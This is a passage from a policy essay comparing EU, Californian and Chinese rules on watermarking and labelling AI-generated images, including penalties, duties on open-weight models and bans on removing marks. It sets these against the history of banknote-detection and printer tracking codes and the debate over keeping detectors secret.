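| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately | Depends on other Chinese laws |
| Who enforces it | Mainly national authorities | The state attorney general, and city and county lawyers | The internet regulator and other agencies |

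China's rules have been in force longest, and its internet regulator has already penalised accounts for posting AI content without labels. These penalties show that the regulator enforces the duty on users, but they do not show whether forgers have stopped removing marks. The European and Californian duties are too recent for their enforcement to show much.

A fine of 3 percent of turnover could cost a large AI company billions of euros. California's penalty of $5,000 a day is small for such a company, though a single violation that continued for a year would cost it about $1.8 million. Neither penalty would deter an anonymous developer who gives away a model and has no business to fine.

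### Downloaded models, removed marks and users' names

Article 50 applies to complete systems, such as apps or websites, and not to the models inside them, so a developer that only publishes an open-weight model has no duty under it to mark images. But Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that being free and open-source does not exempt a complete system. The first draft of the code of practice tried to fill part of this gap by asking developers of open-weight models to build marking into the models, which would make it easier for app developers to comply.

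California puts more responsibility on the model's supplier. If a provider covered by the law licenses its generator to another company, the licence must require that company to keep the generator's ability to add marks. A provider that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From January 2027, sites that offer generators for download must not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required marks.

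This is close to the rule that Rijsbosch and colleagues suggested for Hugging Face, but "knowingly" is an important limit. Without testing, a site may not know whether a hobbyist's cartoon version of a model still adds a mark. Revoking a licence also does not delete copies people already have. The law should still make unmarked generators harder to find on large sites, which could hinder a casual forger.

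China's measures have no special rule for downloaded models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model as a public service must label its output like any other provider. A person who runs one privately must declare that the output is AI-generated when posting it online. A forger who emails a fake receipt to an employer doesn't post it online, so no platform is likely to check it.

China has the broadest ban on removing marks. It prohibits maliciously deleting, altering, hiding or forging labels, and supplying tools that help others do so. The ban on tools is probably the most useful part, because casual forgers depend on easy methods that other people provide. California bars large platforms from knowingly removing origin records when they can technically avoid it. This rule is aimed at the losses The Washington Post found when it tested eight platforms. The EU requires providers to make marks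 robust but does not ban users from removing them.

None of these laws requires the mark to name the user, and California's checking tools must not reveal personal information in a mark. But the unique number that California and China require could identify an account if the provider keeps the right records. Other Chinese rules already require many AI services to verify their users' identities. If a user asks for a file without a visible label, the service must also record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

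The Dutch investigation of forged train tickets shows how much tracing depends on those records. *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* (Canton, 2008) reports that police knew the exact model of printer and asked a distributor who had bought it. The distributor could identify only the batch, so the police left with sales details for about 100 printers. An AI provider with a good log could narrow the search to one account.

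In 2008 Canton quoted Franco Frattini, the EU commissioner for justice, as saying that tracking codes might violate rights to privacy and data protection where they could identify someone. Frattini did not say that manufacturers had broken the law.

### Why agreement was easier for banknotes

The central banks could negotiate with a single trade association whose members made all the world's colour copiers. Computer equipment involved more companies, but a few large firms still dominated ink-jet printers and professional image editing. AI generation involves a few large providers, many small apps and an unknown number of people who modify models at home. Even if the largest companies agree to mark their output, a customer who wants an unmarked picture can look for another generator.

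Rijsbosch and colleagues note that AI providers often want to sell images with no sign that AI made them. Some may want to attract customers who have legitimate reasons to prefer unlabelled pictures, such as advertising agencies. Printer manufacturers, by contrast, lost little by blocking banknote copying, because hardly any of their customers wanted to do it. But AI providers also have a reason to add marks. Training on AI-made pictures can make later models worse, and marks help a company leave these pictures out of its training data.

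Banknotes were also simpler to protect, because a copier had to recognise only one small pattern. An AI picture usually becomes a forgery only when someone uses it to deceive, so lawmakers have asked companies to mark all AI content. This inconveniences many more honest users than blocking banknote copies does.

Central banks shared an interest in protecting their currencies and could pay for the work. Minutes from June 1998 show that Armand's group agreed to divide the costs according to the size of each country's economy. Members had to contribute even to projects that might not benefit them directly. Other countries could join in more cheaply, and eight had already paid for licences to use a second version of the pattern. The employers, insurers and online shops that lose money to fake pictures have no similar organisation, and many of their losses are too small to justify paying for one.

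Counterfeiting money is also a crime almost everywhere, including in many countries that disagree about what people should be free to publish. In 1929 governments agreed in Geneva to punish the counterfeiting of foreign money as well as their own. A manufacturer could therefore sell the same protected copier in most countries without taking a political side. AI labels are more sensitive because they also apply to satire and political pictures.

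These advantages made voluntary adoption possible, but the central banks still had to compromise when the copier makers or Adobe objected to a design. A law can override such objections, but it can also force companies to use a method that works poorly.

### Secrecy and published standards

The central banks argued for secrecy on the grounds that forgers would try to defeat any detector they understood. Secrecy also had relatively few drawbacks, because only the detector had to recognise the pattern and the public did not need to know about it.

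Security expert Bruce Schneier praised the technology, according to CRN. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, said that Adobe should have told its customers about it prominently, and wondered how closely the company had been able to inspect the code. These views are compatible, because blocking banknotes can be a good idea even if customers deserve to know about it.

The stronger objection to secrecy is that it weakens public control. In 2003 EU governments agreed to fund a Europol database for tracing colour copies, which would include personal data. *Tracking dots in printers* found that the official document described the system only as a way to identify "offset processes", so most readers would not have known that it traced ordinary office copiers. It is unclear how much the ministers knew. According to EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints*, the Dutch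 economics minister later agreed that manufacturers should inform customers about tracking codes, but did not require them to.

A compulsory AI mark cannot rely on the same secrecy, because small developers need to know how to add it and thousands of unrelated platforms must be able to read it. It would also be unfair to fine a company for breaking a technical rule it was not allowed to see. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Golaszewski and colleagues could report faults in Content Credentials because anyone can read the C2PA standard, and collectors could expose the Pokémon cards because EFF had published the printer code.

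Anyone can safely check a digital signature, but publishing a watermark's detector would help forgers remove the mark. A sensible compromise is to announce that the watermark exists and let anyone check a file, but keep the detector on the provider's computers. California's law allows this. It requires providers to offer a free checking tool but lets them limit access to it when there is a demonstrable security risk.
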